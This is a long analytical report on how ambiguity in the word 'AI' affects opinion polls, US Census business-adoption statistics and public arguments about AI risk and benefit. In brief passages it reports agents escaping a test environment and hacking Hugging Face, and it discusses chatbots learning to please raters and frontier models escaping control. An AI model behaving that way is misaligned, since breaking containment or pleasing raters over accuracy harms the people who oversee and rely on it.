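Mentioning AI lowered the score for police by 0.80 points and the score for companies by 0.42. Mentioning "machine learning" instead lowered each score by about 70% as much. Most of the penalty for AI therefore remains when the question uses a plainer term that has appeared in far fewer films.

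Collins and Jones tested each tool against the version with no tool, but did not test "AI" against "machine learning". As a rough check, if the answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the gap between the two terms is a little over two standard errors for the police (0.25 points) and a little over one for companies (0.13 points). The word "AI" therefore probably hurts the police slightly more than "machine learning" does, but the difference for companies could easily be chance.

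The study calls the penalties for AI "uniquely severe", but its figures for companies don't support this, since implicit bias training reduced trust in companies slightly more than AI did. Some of the penalty may come from mentioning any unfamiliar or controversial tool. Trust in hospitals fell 0.36 points when the question mentioned AI, while trust in government agencies rose about 0.2 points from a very low base, which would not happen if the word had a fixed bad reputation.

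The survey did not define AI, partly because questions were limited to 175 characters. Collins and Jones accept that respondents may have had different things in mind, but they are more confident in their measurements because "AI" and "machine learning" had similar effects throughout. That is reasonable if respondents treated the two terms as near-synonyms. But respondents could equally have pictured face recognition for one and crime forecasting for the other and disliked both, and the averages would look the same.

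### Which technologies Americans count as AI

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans to test whether people classify technologies differently when given different terms. Each respondent saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked which of ten applications used it. The applications included virtual assistants, Google Search, Google Translate, film recommendations, driverless cars and industrial robots.

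For nine of the ten applications, the share of people who ticked the box depended on the term. Zhang and Dafoe used an F-test, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them. Because they ran ten tests, they used a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. The term mattered most for industrial robots, followed by Google Search. Social robots, which interact with people, were the only application where it made no detectable difference.

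People asked about machine learning ticked about as many boxes as people asked about AI, but not the same ones. Those asked about automation ticked about one more box on average. People who rushed through the survey ticked fewer boxes whatever term they saw, so an empty box doesn't always reflect an opinion.

In a separate experiment in the same survey, respondents said whether they agreed that a technology needs careful management. Some saw "AI", some "robots" and some "AI and robots", and the wording made no significant difference. Respondents drew clear distinctions when they sorted applications but none when they gave a general opinion. Pollsters therefore can't infer from consistent answers to the general question that everyone has the same technology in mind. Dreksler and colleagues conflate the two experiments when they report that the terms made little difference to which applications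 people named and conclude that the words refer to overlapping concepts.

People may not picture the AI they use most, either. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) suggest that most interaction with AI is with systems embedded in services such as search and online shopping. They also observe that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the software that chooses which posts to show, a fake account that posts like a person, or a topic that users argue about.

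### How approval can fall when no opinion changes

If people who picture different systems give different answers, a poll can change simply because the pictures change. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30% of the people who picture a chatbot approve of AI, and 60% of the people who picture anything else. If s is the share who picture a chatbot, the poll will measure

approval = 0.30 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s).

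Suppose 30% of respondents who picture a chatbot approve of AI, compared with 60% of those who picture something else. When 30% of respondents picture a chatbot, overall approval is (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 51%. Some years later 80% picture a chatbot, and approval is (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 36%. A newspaper would report that approval of AI had dropped by 15 points, although people's opinions of chatbots and of everything else had not changed.

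A real loss of approval can produce the same headline, for example, if the share of respondents who picture chatbots stays at 30% but approval falls by 15 points in both groups.

| | Share picturing a chatbot | Approval among them | Approval among the rest | Measured approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| After, if only the pictures change | 80% | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| After, if only the opinions change | 30% | 15% | 45% | 36% |

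The poll's total can't distinguish the last two rows, and in practice both changes could happen at once. If C and O are approval among those who picture chatbots and other systems, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later polls, the change in measured approval is

(s₂ − s₁)(C₁ − O₁) + s₂(C₂ − C₁) + (1 − s₂)(O₂ − O₁).

The first term comes from changes in what people picture, and the others come from changes in their opinions. In the invented example, the first term is 0.5 × (−0.3), or −15 points, and the others are zero.

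To fill in this formula, a pollster has to ask people what they pictured as "AI". It is best to ask this right after the question about approval, since asking earlier might influence the answer. The pollster can then group people by what they pictured and track approval within each group from year to year.

People who picture chatbots may be younger than those who don't, or more worried about technology in general. If the worried people are the ones who switch from picturing search engines to picturing chatbots, approval will fall in the chatbot group and rise among the rest, even if nobody changes their mind.

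Pollsters can use a split sample to distinguish a change in opinion from a change in what "AI" means to people. They ask a random half of respondents about "AI" and the other half about a system described without the word, such as software that uses someone's past payments to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. If approval of "AI" falls over several years while approval of the described system holds steady, the meaning of the word has probably changed. If both fall together, people have probably changed their minds about software that makes decisions. Interviewing the same people each time would also show whether those whose approval fell were the ones who had begun to picture something new.

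Few surveys come close to tracking how people's picture of AI changes over time. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American survey that tracked attitudes to AI. Britain's business department ran one from 2019 to 2022, ending around the time ChatGPT appeared. The best they found was a German survey that interviewed about a thousand people at regular intervals between 2020 and 2024, and asked them which tasks AI can do and where it should be used.

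### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of a fall in approval comes from Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, weighting both samples to match the adult population. Both times, they asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or release from prison.

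Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who thought only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions. The milder answers barely changed, so the change was mostly an increase in outright rejection.

Baumann and colleagues defined "AI" more carefully than most pollsters. Before the questions, they told respondents that it meant software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. Their examples were digital assistants such as Siri, self-driving cars, personal recommendations, robots, social media moderation and face recognition. They also asked respondents to put aside unrealistic machines like Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films.

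Giving respondents a paragraph defining AI should have limited any drift in meaning, but the researchers are not sure that it did. They warn that the fall may partly reflect "evolving conceptions of what constitutes 'AI'", and that some respondents may have imagined machines far more autonomous than the statistical models now in use. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, so the definition had to compete with the impressions of AI they already had.

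The question about loans described a decision based on a person's credit history, the same information that credit scores use. Between the two surveys, the amount of human control that people wanted rose from 2.55 to 2.81, on a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone). A logistic regression fitted in 2021 was still the same formula in 2023, but respondents may have learned something about such formulas that worried them, or they may have begun to picture ChatGPT reviewing their finances.

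Baumann and colleagues think news stories about language models making things up probably contributed to the fall. If people applied those stories to credit scoring, they confused two kinds of AI. But a respondent in 2023 might reasonably have expected lenders to start using language models, in which case a lower rating was a sensible opinion about a different system.

Outright rejection rose by about 6 points. According to the formula, if an extra 50% of respondents had come to picture a chatbot, a 12-point gap in rejection between those who picture chatbots and those who don't would explain the whole rise. If only an extra 20% had, the gap would need to be 31 points. A 12-point gap seems quite believable, and a 31-point gap much less so. Nobody asked the Swiss respondents what they pictured, so the actual increase is unknown.

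Acceptance also fell unevenly. It stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees and dropped among those with less education. Among women it fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, but among men only for loans. Opinions could have changed faster in some groups than in others, but the meaning of the word could have too, since Baumann and colleagues suggest that education and gender may affect which accounts of AI people come across. The study shows that Swiss people became less willing to accept something called AI in important decisions. That is enough for a bank or hospital that plans to advertise its software as AI, but a regulator deciding whether credit scoring needs stricter rules would also need to know what the respondents imagined.

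### Telling people what AI is

Pollsters could try a better definition of AI. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, was published in May 2026 but reports research from 2022 to 2024.

In a pilot survey, 250 people described AI in their own words. Four ideas recurred: that AI imitates human intelligence, that humans create it, that it is a form of computation, and that it is a conscious being that acts by itself. The respondents then rated nine statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness", read one of five short definitions, and rated the same statements again.

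All five definitions described AI as finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two that worked best defined it as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and as something that can process data and find patterns but "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Both made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns and less likely to describe it as conscious. Another definition, which denied that AI could make meaning or predictions like humans, worked less well. It could also mislead people, since predicting is most of what AI systems do.

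These results are modest. Only 21% of respondents said their understanding had changed. Everyone in the pilot read some definition, so part of the improvement could have come from seeing the same statements twice. One of the nine statements was that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", and a person who has just read this in a definition may agree with it without picturing AI any differently.

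Larger experiments followed, with 7,867 American adults and comparison groups who read nothing. Two messages about the people who design, test and use AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%, though one of these effects was only marginally significant. (Experiments on removing human-like language from descriptions of AI belong with the proposals for replacing the word.)

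The FrameWorks Institute's preferred definitions have another drawback for a pollster in 2026. "Identifying patterns in large amounts of data" describes credit scoring and face recognition well, but not the writing that a chatbot appears to do. A respondent who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may notice the mismatch and keep thinking of ChatGPT anyway. One of the institute's later messages addressed this by listing spam filters, fraud alerts and film recommendations, then introducing generative AI separately. That is clearer, but it divides AI into two categories, and a pollster who does that might as well ask about each one separately.

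### Whether steady worry is enough to guide policy

Some would argue that this matters little because the public gives the same message however it is asked, and there is good evidence for that view. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, whichever term they saw, and 88% of people in the European Union had agreed with a similar statement. Dreksler and colleagues find general support for regulation across many surveys, along with low to middling trust in technology companies to regulate themselves. In the American trust experiment, the term "machine learning" caused most of the drop in trust that "AI" caused. A politician who reads these results as a demand for some kind of oversight is probably right.

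But the statement about careful management is easy to agree with. It doesn't mention cost or who would do the managing, and hardly anyone favours managing a powerful technology carelessly. When more than four in five people agree with a statement, there is little room for wording to make a difference. The steady answers may therefore reflect the question more than the public's views.

Answers are less steady when the questions are more demanding. The same Americans' support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", a far more capable kind of AI, was about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale than their support for developing "AI". In a 2023 British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43%, the largest group, thought the two were equal. Some of that group may have had no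 strong view. Others may have been averaging their views of different uses of AI. For example, someone might like spam filters but dislike face recognition in shops.

Legislators also can't tell from general worry about AI what they should regulate. Supporters of California's frontier-model law and Colorado's law on automated decisions could both say that the public wants AI controlled, yet the two laws cover almost entirely different systems. Voters may be picturing a chatbot or a biased hiring program, so their general support for regulation doesn't show whether they want rules on credit scoring, limits on training computation, or both.

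Specific questions are more useful here, even when they contain the word "AI". In the Swiss surveys, only about 3% of people accepted AI deciding without human oversight to stop a patient's treatment, while around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news. Baumann and colleagues found that prison release, hiring and stopping treatment were the least accepted uses in both 2022 and 2023, although overall acceptance fell between those years. The British participants who compared machines with humans at thirteen tasks also gave similar ratings whichever of the ten terms they had seen. The public's view of which decisions a machine should make therefore seems more stable across wordings and years than its opinion of AI.

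## The US Census question on business use of AI

A company's answer to a survey question about whether it uses AI depends on what it counts as AI and what it counts as use. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed only the part of its question about use, and the measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to 17%.

The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and divides them into six panels, so that each business gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses replied in each two-week round. Few surveys of firms are as large or as frequent, so economists rely on it heavily.

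### The old wording and the new one

From September 2023 the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since 17 November 2025 it has asked about use "in any of its business functions".

The Census Bureau chose the narrow wording deliberately. It originally wanted to capture significant use of AI, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts such use with "simple tasks like drafting emails".

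It is hard to separate using AI to produce goods or services from using it elsewhere in a business. A bakery that uses machine learning to forecast how many loaves to bake is arguably using AI to produce goods, while one that has ChatGPT write its advertisements is not. But an advertising agency that has ChatGPT write advertisements for clients is using AI to produce a service.

The Census Bureau planned to test a broader set of questions in cognitive interviews, in which a researcher goes through a questionnaire with someone and asks how they arrived at each answer. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* allowed for up to 30 interviews between January and March 2025, with priority for companies that already used AI. The draft script included the question "What does Artificial Intelligence mean to you?"

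However, the reported reasons for the change were about "use". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old phrase was vague to the average respondent, and that a software company, for example, might not know how to answer. The phrase also missed back-office work in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells corporate cards and has its own index of AI adoption to promote, but it reports that the Bureau, citing respondents, gave much the same reasons.

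### Why the jump came from "use"

Both versions of the question list the same examples of AI: machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles human language), virtual agents and voice recognition. A business owner who thought of ChatGPT when answering in September had no new reason to think of something else in November. The jump therefore came from the scope of "use", not the meaning of "AI".

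Neither a new set of businesses nor real growth explains the jump. The Census Bureau used the same yearly sample from July 2025 to July 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. A government shutdown interrupted the survey from 1 October to 13 November, which left some time for real growth. But by Allen's figures, use under the old wording had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 0.65 points in two months, and the jump was about 7 points.

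The differences between industries also fit this explanation. Measured use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from roughly 5% of firms to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services such as law, accounting and consulting, from about 23% to 33%. The old question left out office work at factories because that work is clearly separate from the goods they make, but it already covered much of the office work at consultancies, where that work is mostly the service itself.

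Comparing two versions of a question that differ in one respect helps show whether the word "AI" distorted a statistic. The Bureau kept the word when it changed the scope of its question, whereas the experiments on attitudes used different terms for the same task.

### How people used the low figures

In the autumn of 2023, the survey found that 3.8% of businesses used AI to produce goods and services. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) has an accurate title, but its first sentence omits the restriction to producing goods and services and describes the technology as "yet to be widely adopted by businesses".

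*The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) noted that close to 86% of companies reported no use of AI, and took this to suggest that many firms had not yet found a compelling business case for it. That doesn't follow from answers to the old question, because a firm that had found an excellent business case for AI only in its accounts department should have answered no.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same data that seemed to show large companies retreating from AI, with use falling from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI had reached about 30% by February 2026 under the new wording and about 40% by October. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to say exactly how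 the trend under the old wording would have continued, but a lasting retreat looks unlikely.

The low figures also puzzled economists. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census figure for firms was 5% to 7%. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), several early papers read this as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Researchers then asked why workers had adopted AI faster than their employers and what that meant for productivity. The paper calls the disconnect "mostly illusory".

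The belief that AI is spreading slowly has survived the new wording of the Census question. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, still finds diffusion "quite low" in many sectors. Even in the information sector, which has the highest rate, more than six in ten businesses were not using AI for anything. He adds that AI is slow only by the standard of social media, since factories took 45 years to get 78% of their capacity from electric motors. In his April 2026 slides, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau called adoption "still low – but growing" and thought it unsurprising that there was so little evidence of AI raising productivity. These judgments are fair given a rate of 17% or 18%, but the old figure would have been much weaker evidence for them because it counted only some of the users.

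The old series was still good for measuring growth, since the Bureau asked the same question throughout. People who quoted only the level missed that the share of businesses reporting AI use had more than doubled, from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

### Eurostat's list and the 34% projection

The meaning of "AI" matters more in comparisons with Europe. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that asks firms whether they use any of eight listed technologies for any purpose, instead of relying on the general term. The list includes machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and language generation. A manager who wouldn't describe the company's invoice scanner as AI may still tick "image recognition".

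The European survey also asks what firms use AI for. Among firms that use it, about 35% use it in marketing and sales and 31% in organising the business, but only 21% in production. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average about five times the share using it in production.

The St. Louis Fed economists applied this relationship to the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms answering the old Census question said they used AI to produce goods or services, and five times that is 35%. The economists' estimate, based on the figures for each country, is 34%, which would put the United States roughly level with the Netherlands. This assumes that American firms divide their use of AI between production and everything else as European firms do.

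When the Bureau soon began asking its new question, 17% of businesses reported using AI, half the projected share. The old question had reached 10% by the autumn, and the same method applied to that figure predicts 45%, which makes the gap even larger. The broad measure is about five times the narrow one in Europe, but only 1.7 times in the United States.

The economists looked at two explanations. One is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but doing the same with the American data makes little difference. They think the other, Eurostat's list of technologies, is more promising, because a general term with a few examples may lead firms to overlook AI they use. The Bureau's occasional longer questionnaires, which cover more technologies or more business functions, do find higher rates of AI use.

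This can explain why American totals are low, but it doesn't fully explain the failed projection. Suppose the general term makes half of all AI-using firms answer no, whatever they use it for. A list would then double the 17%, but it would also double the production figure the economists projected from, so the ratio would still be 1.7. The explanation works only if firms overlook AI in marketing or accounting much more often than in production. That is quite possible, since a company probably notices a camera system that inspects its products more than a feature in its mailing software.

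Americans may also have read "producing goods or services" more broadly than Europeans read the category for production. The high figure for professional services under the old wording suggests they did. If so, multiplying 7% by five gave too high an estimate. Allen suggests another explanation, that businesses used to the old question may keep assuming the Bureau is asking only about substantial use. Nobody has yet determined how much each of these contributes.

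### What businesses seem to count as AI

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) defines AI in a footnote as software that can perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Its examples include predictive analytics, decision-making systems and even "data analytics". Credit scores, face-recognition classifiers and chatbots all fit this definition easily.

Businesses can't be applying this definition literally. Almost every company has email with a spam filter, and spam filters use machine learning, so close to 100% of businesses would say they use AI if they were. In May 2026, only 34% of finance and insurance businesses said they used AI, though many of the others presumably rely on credit scores or fraud checks. The survey therefore measures how many businesses use something they think of as AI.

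But they may not all think of chatbots. Allen also reports on the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which put the question to executives in November 2025. About 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, but only 54% at firms that used LLMs. If executives had taken "AI" to mean chatbots, the two numbers would have been much closer.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census, September 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
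| Census, November 2025 | Firms using AI in any function | 17% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses LLMs | 54% |

Vocabulary doesn't explain most of the spread in these results. The Census counts every firm equally, and most firms are tiny. Imagine nine shops with five employees each and one company with 500. If only the large company uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but 92% of workers have an employer that does.

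Listing technologies reminds people of AI they had forgotten, but it may also lead a firm with an ordinary sales spreadsheet to tick a box. The Bureau's draft for an earlier AI supplement, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, listed 18 technologies, from neural networks to augmented reality, marketing automation and data analytics. A list does not guarantee a high figure, however. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a 2018 government survey of 850,000 firms that covered five technologies, and found that fewer than 6% used any of them.

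A cleaner test would ask half of a sample of businesses whether they use "AI" and the other half whether they use any of the technologies on Eurostat's list, with the same wording about use. The difference in reported use would show how much the general term leaves out.

### The 2026 supplement and the latest figures

Between November 2025 and early 2026, the Bureau added a long set of questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%, so the results could be skewed if firms interested in AI were more willing to answer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Census researchers and others, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy (45%) and information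 technology (41%). Production was among the least common, which helps to explain why the old question missed so much AI use.

The supplement also asked whether employees used AI to help with their work, and 23% of firms said yes. At least one firm in twenty therefore had staff using AI but did not report AI in any business function. An owner may not count an employee's use of ChatGPT as use by the business. But this question also mentioned writing emails and summarising documents, which could have brought chatbots to mind, so the comparison is less clean than the one offered by the change of November 2025. A separate question about generative AI named ChatGPT, Claude and other products, so its meaning was much clearer. Among firms whose staff used such tools, 85% used them for writing or editing. Only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment.

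Measured use has continued to rise, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied.

The Bureau then had to change the word itself, because in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term as whatever the 2020 federal definition of AI covers, so a lender's logistic regression presumably now counts as Super Intelligence. Willison found that since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. The question still covers every business function.

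The share answering yes was 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks to 1 November. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know", up from 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. The Bureau replaced the examples at the same time, with phrases such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing", so the effect of the name cannot be separated from that of the examples. Keeping the old name in brackets probably prevented a larger effect.

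## Arguments that treat narrow classifiers and frontier models as one thing

Speakers in a debate, unlike legislators and pollsters, don't have to decide what they mean by "AI". They can cite evidence about a face-matching system and draw a conclusion about a frontier model, and few listeners will notice that the meaning of the word has changed.

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Dahlgren quotes in *AI is not AI is not AI*. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, though one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, people call their vehicle dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive.

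A substitution test can catch this mistake. It replaces "AI" in each premise with the system the evidence is about, and in the conclusion with the system the speaker wants to judge. If the systems differ, the argument needs another premise to connect them, which people can then debate openly. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* suggests an earlier version of the test, which replaces "AI" with "machine learning". If the sentence stops making sense, it probably never made much. Its main example is Predictim, a company that claimed to rate babysitters' characters with "advanced artificial intelligence". The product sounds much less impressive when described as software that scans social media posts for "attitude", a quality nobody has defined. But "machine learning" is too general a substitute for the arguments below, since it covers both credit scoring and frontier models.

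### Climate models and data centres

People often defend the building of frontier models by citing the good that specialised systems do. On 23 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. He added that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI", as Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports. Luccioni and LaCroix object that Huang doesn't say which kind of AI. The argument they have in mind goes roughly like this:

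1. AI helps to fight climate change.
2. Building more data centres gives the world more AI.
3. So building more data centres helps to fight climate change.

The systems that help most, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, are predictive models for materials science, climate modelling and wildlife monitoring. These are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models. The data centres now being built are mainly for large language models. The premises are therefore about different systems, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If the first premise is also about language models, the argument is valid, but that premise then needs evidence, and Luccioni and LaCroix find little proof that language models are useful in climate work.

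They also cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts of power, almost half the average load on the American grid, to handle all of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, enough to run a microwave oven for twenty minutes, and none of it would be used to run a climate model.

However, Huang may have been making a different argument. According to 冷眸's (2026) summary in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of the interview, he thinks AI will raise fossil fuel use for now but speed up investment in sustainable energy in the long run. On this reading, the benefit comes from the data centres' own demand for electricity, so the argument is about the same systems throughout. It could still be wrong, since Luccioni and LaCroix report that many developers install gas generators on site because renewable plants and grid connections take too long. But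 that would be a mistake about energy investment, which clearer terms for AI wouldn't correct.

Huang also habitually uses "AI" broadly. He describes the industry as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. His model layer includes chemistry, biology, physics and self-driving models as well as language models. This broad usage is natural for him because his company sells chips to the developers of all these models.

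Jacobin collects similar promises from other technology leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wonders if AI might deliver the "perfect battery", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for carbon removal and lab-grown meat. Amodei's promise passes the substitution test because his 2024 essay is explicitly about future general models. His forecast may turn out to be false, but it doesn't rely on the record of a protein-folding program. Jacobin is sceptical of all these promises, but itself conflates two kinds of system when it writes that "the technology" can already predict protein structures and outperform people on humanity's hardest tests. AlphaFold, a specialised system, became famous for predicting protein structures, while the test results come mostly from general models.

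### Click predictors, admissions software and frontier risk

Conversely, some people who worry about advanced AI cite harm done by much simpler systems. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the software that chooses social media posts by scoring how likely a user is to click on each one. He argued that this software can get more clicks by making users more predictable, for instance by nudging them towards extreme views. He then asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

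1. AI has harmed people by pursuing the wrong objective.
2. Frontier models are AI.
3. So frontier models could harm people by pursuing the wrong objective.

Once the systems are named, the first premise is about click predictors, and the second would have to be that frontier models are click predictors, which is false. But Russell's argument holds up better than Huang's because he gives a mechanism. The software maximises clicks, which its makers chose as an imperfect measure of what they or their users want. The second premise can therefore become "frontier models also learn from an imperfect measure of what people want", which is true because developers train them on measures such as people's ratings of answers.

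The repaired argument supports a modest conclusion, that a chatbot may learn to please its raters instead of being right. To reach catastrophe it needs further premises about what the model is able to do and what access it has, and the click predictor provides no evidence for those. (Researchers also dispute how far recommendation software has actually made anyone more extreme.)

A wrongful arrest after a false face match is very poor evidence that a frontier model might escape its developer's control, since the face matcher could only report a match. But it is good evidence that police officers and other officials sometimes act on a machine's output without checking it, which they could also do with a frontier model. The accusations after the Minab strike show how quickly people skip asking what an incident is evidence for, since suspicion moved from the Pentagon's targeting software to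 Claude with little evidence about what Claude had done.

Luccioni and LaCroix come close to making the same mistake, although they are writing about it. They discuss the 2026 protests by French secondary school pupils, who were angry about underfunding, long hours and Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. In the same passage, they criticise politicians and companies for diverting money to "frontier AI" infrastructure. Parcoursup distributes offers by rules that people wrote, using the universities' own rankings of applicants. Anger about it is a reason to examine admissions, but has no bearing on whether frontier models are dangerous. The passage is reasonable as a complaint about public spending, which may be all they intended.

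### A failed forecast about radiologists

The simplest argument against frontier risk is that AI has been around for decades without causing a catastrophe. That is true of chess engines, spam filters and credit scores, but none of them can write and run its own programs, so their record is weak evidence about systems that can. Agents built on frontier models have a record of only a few years, and it includes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

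Huang instead pointed to the track record of people who predict disaster, which *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as calling "horrible." When Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who has estimated a 10% chance that AI destroys society, Huang replied that Hinton had once advised people to stop training as radiologists.

1. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, and he was wrong.
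2. Hinton now says that AI may destroy society.
3. So he is probably wrong again.

Here "AI" means an image classifier in the first premise and a frontier model in the second. Both premises are still true if we replace "AI" with the name of each system. But the argument lacks a reason to think that someone who misjudged classifiers will also misjudge frontier models, and that reason has to be about Hinton.

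In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he didn't know what they do besides interpret images. Cantrill says people who predict disaster from AI make the same mistake about viruses and nuclear weapons, which they haven't studied either. This is the best version of the argument because it identifies one error behind both forecasts. But a single failed forecast about hospital staffing is a small sample. Cantrill also objects to treating authority on one kind of system as authority on another, and by that standard a mistake about radiology shouldn't count for much in an argument about pathogens.

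He recommends a report on extinction risk by three researchers at RAND, an American research institute. They consulted 11 of their colleagues, including six experts on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out experts on AI. They asked which capabilities AI would need to cause extinction in each scenario. Asking about capabilities avoids the ambiguity of the word "AI", because one can then check whether a particular system has a particular capability. That check still requires people who understand frontier models.

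Huang's other complaint, that the 10% figure isn't based on research, is fair. Scribner notes that Hinton himself told CNN in August that such estimates are a "wild guess". But if the risk can't be calculated, nobody can confidently say it is close to zero either. Huang doesn't quite say it is, and he told Klein that the laboratories should be shut down if they can't contain their experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more careful reason for doubting the most extreme predictions. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Narayanan defended this view in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*. According to the episode's summary, the two believe AI is close enough to past revolutionary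 technologies to give people a road map. They don't rely on the safe record of spam filters, so their argument passes the substitution test. One can still doubt the comparison, since electricity doesn't pursue goals, but that is a dispute about frontier models themselves.

### Coding tools, protests and blanket restrictions

People also judge all AI by what they dislike about chatbots and other language model tools. Luccioni and LaCroix, for example, question whether AI makes workers more productive. They cite a 2025 experiment in which programmers expected AI coding tools to save them 24% of their time but took 19% longer.

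1. AI slowed programmers down.
2. Employers are buying AI to make their staff more productive.
3. So employers are probably wasting their money.

Once the systems are named, the first premise is about the coding assistants of early 2025, while the second covers anything from transcription software to a fraud detector, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Luccioni and LaCroix see the same problem in the opposite claim, that "AI" in general will improve workplaces. They accept that coding assistants and transcription tools may help with some tasks, but point out that this doesn't establish the general claim. The same caution should apply to bad results. The date matters too, because a coding assistant from early 2025 and one from late 2026 may have very little in common besides a brand name.

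Fear of the most advanced systems can also lead people to demand restrictions on all AI. Luccioni and LaCroix quote the headline "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down".

1. AI may escape human control.
2. People should shut down anything that may escape human control.
3. So people should shut down AI.

The first premise is plausible only for frontier models and the agents built on them, so the conclusion can apply only to those. The loose wording does little damage in a headline, because hardly anybody who shares such a headline wants to switch off spam filters. It does more damage in a rule. For example, a draft federal contract clause would have obliged a contractor to try to keep a fraud-detection formula nonpartisan.

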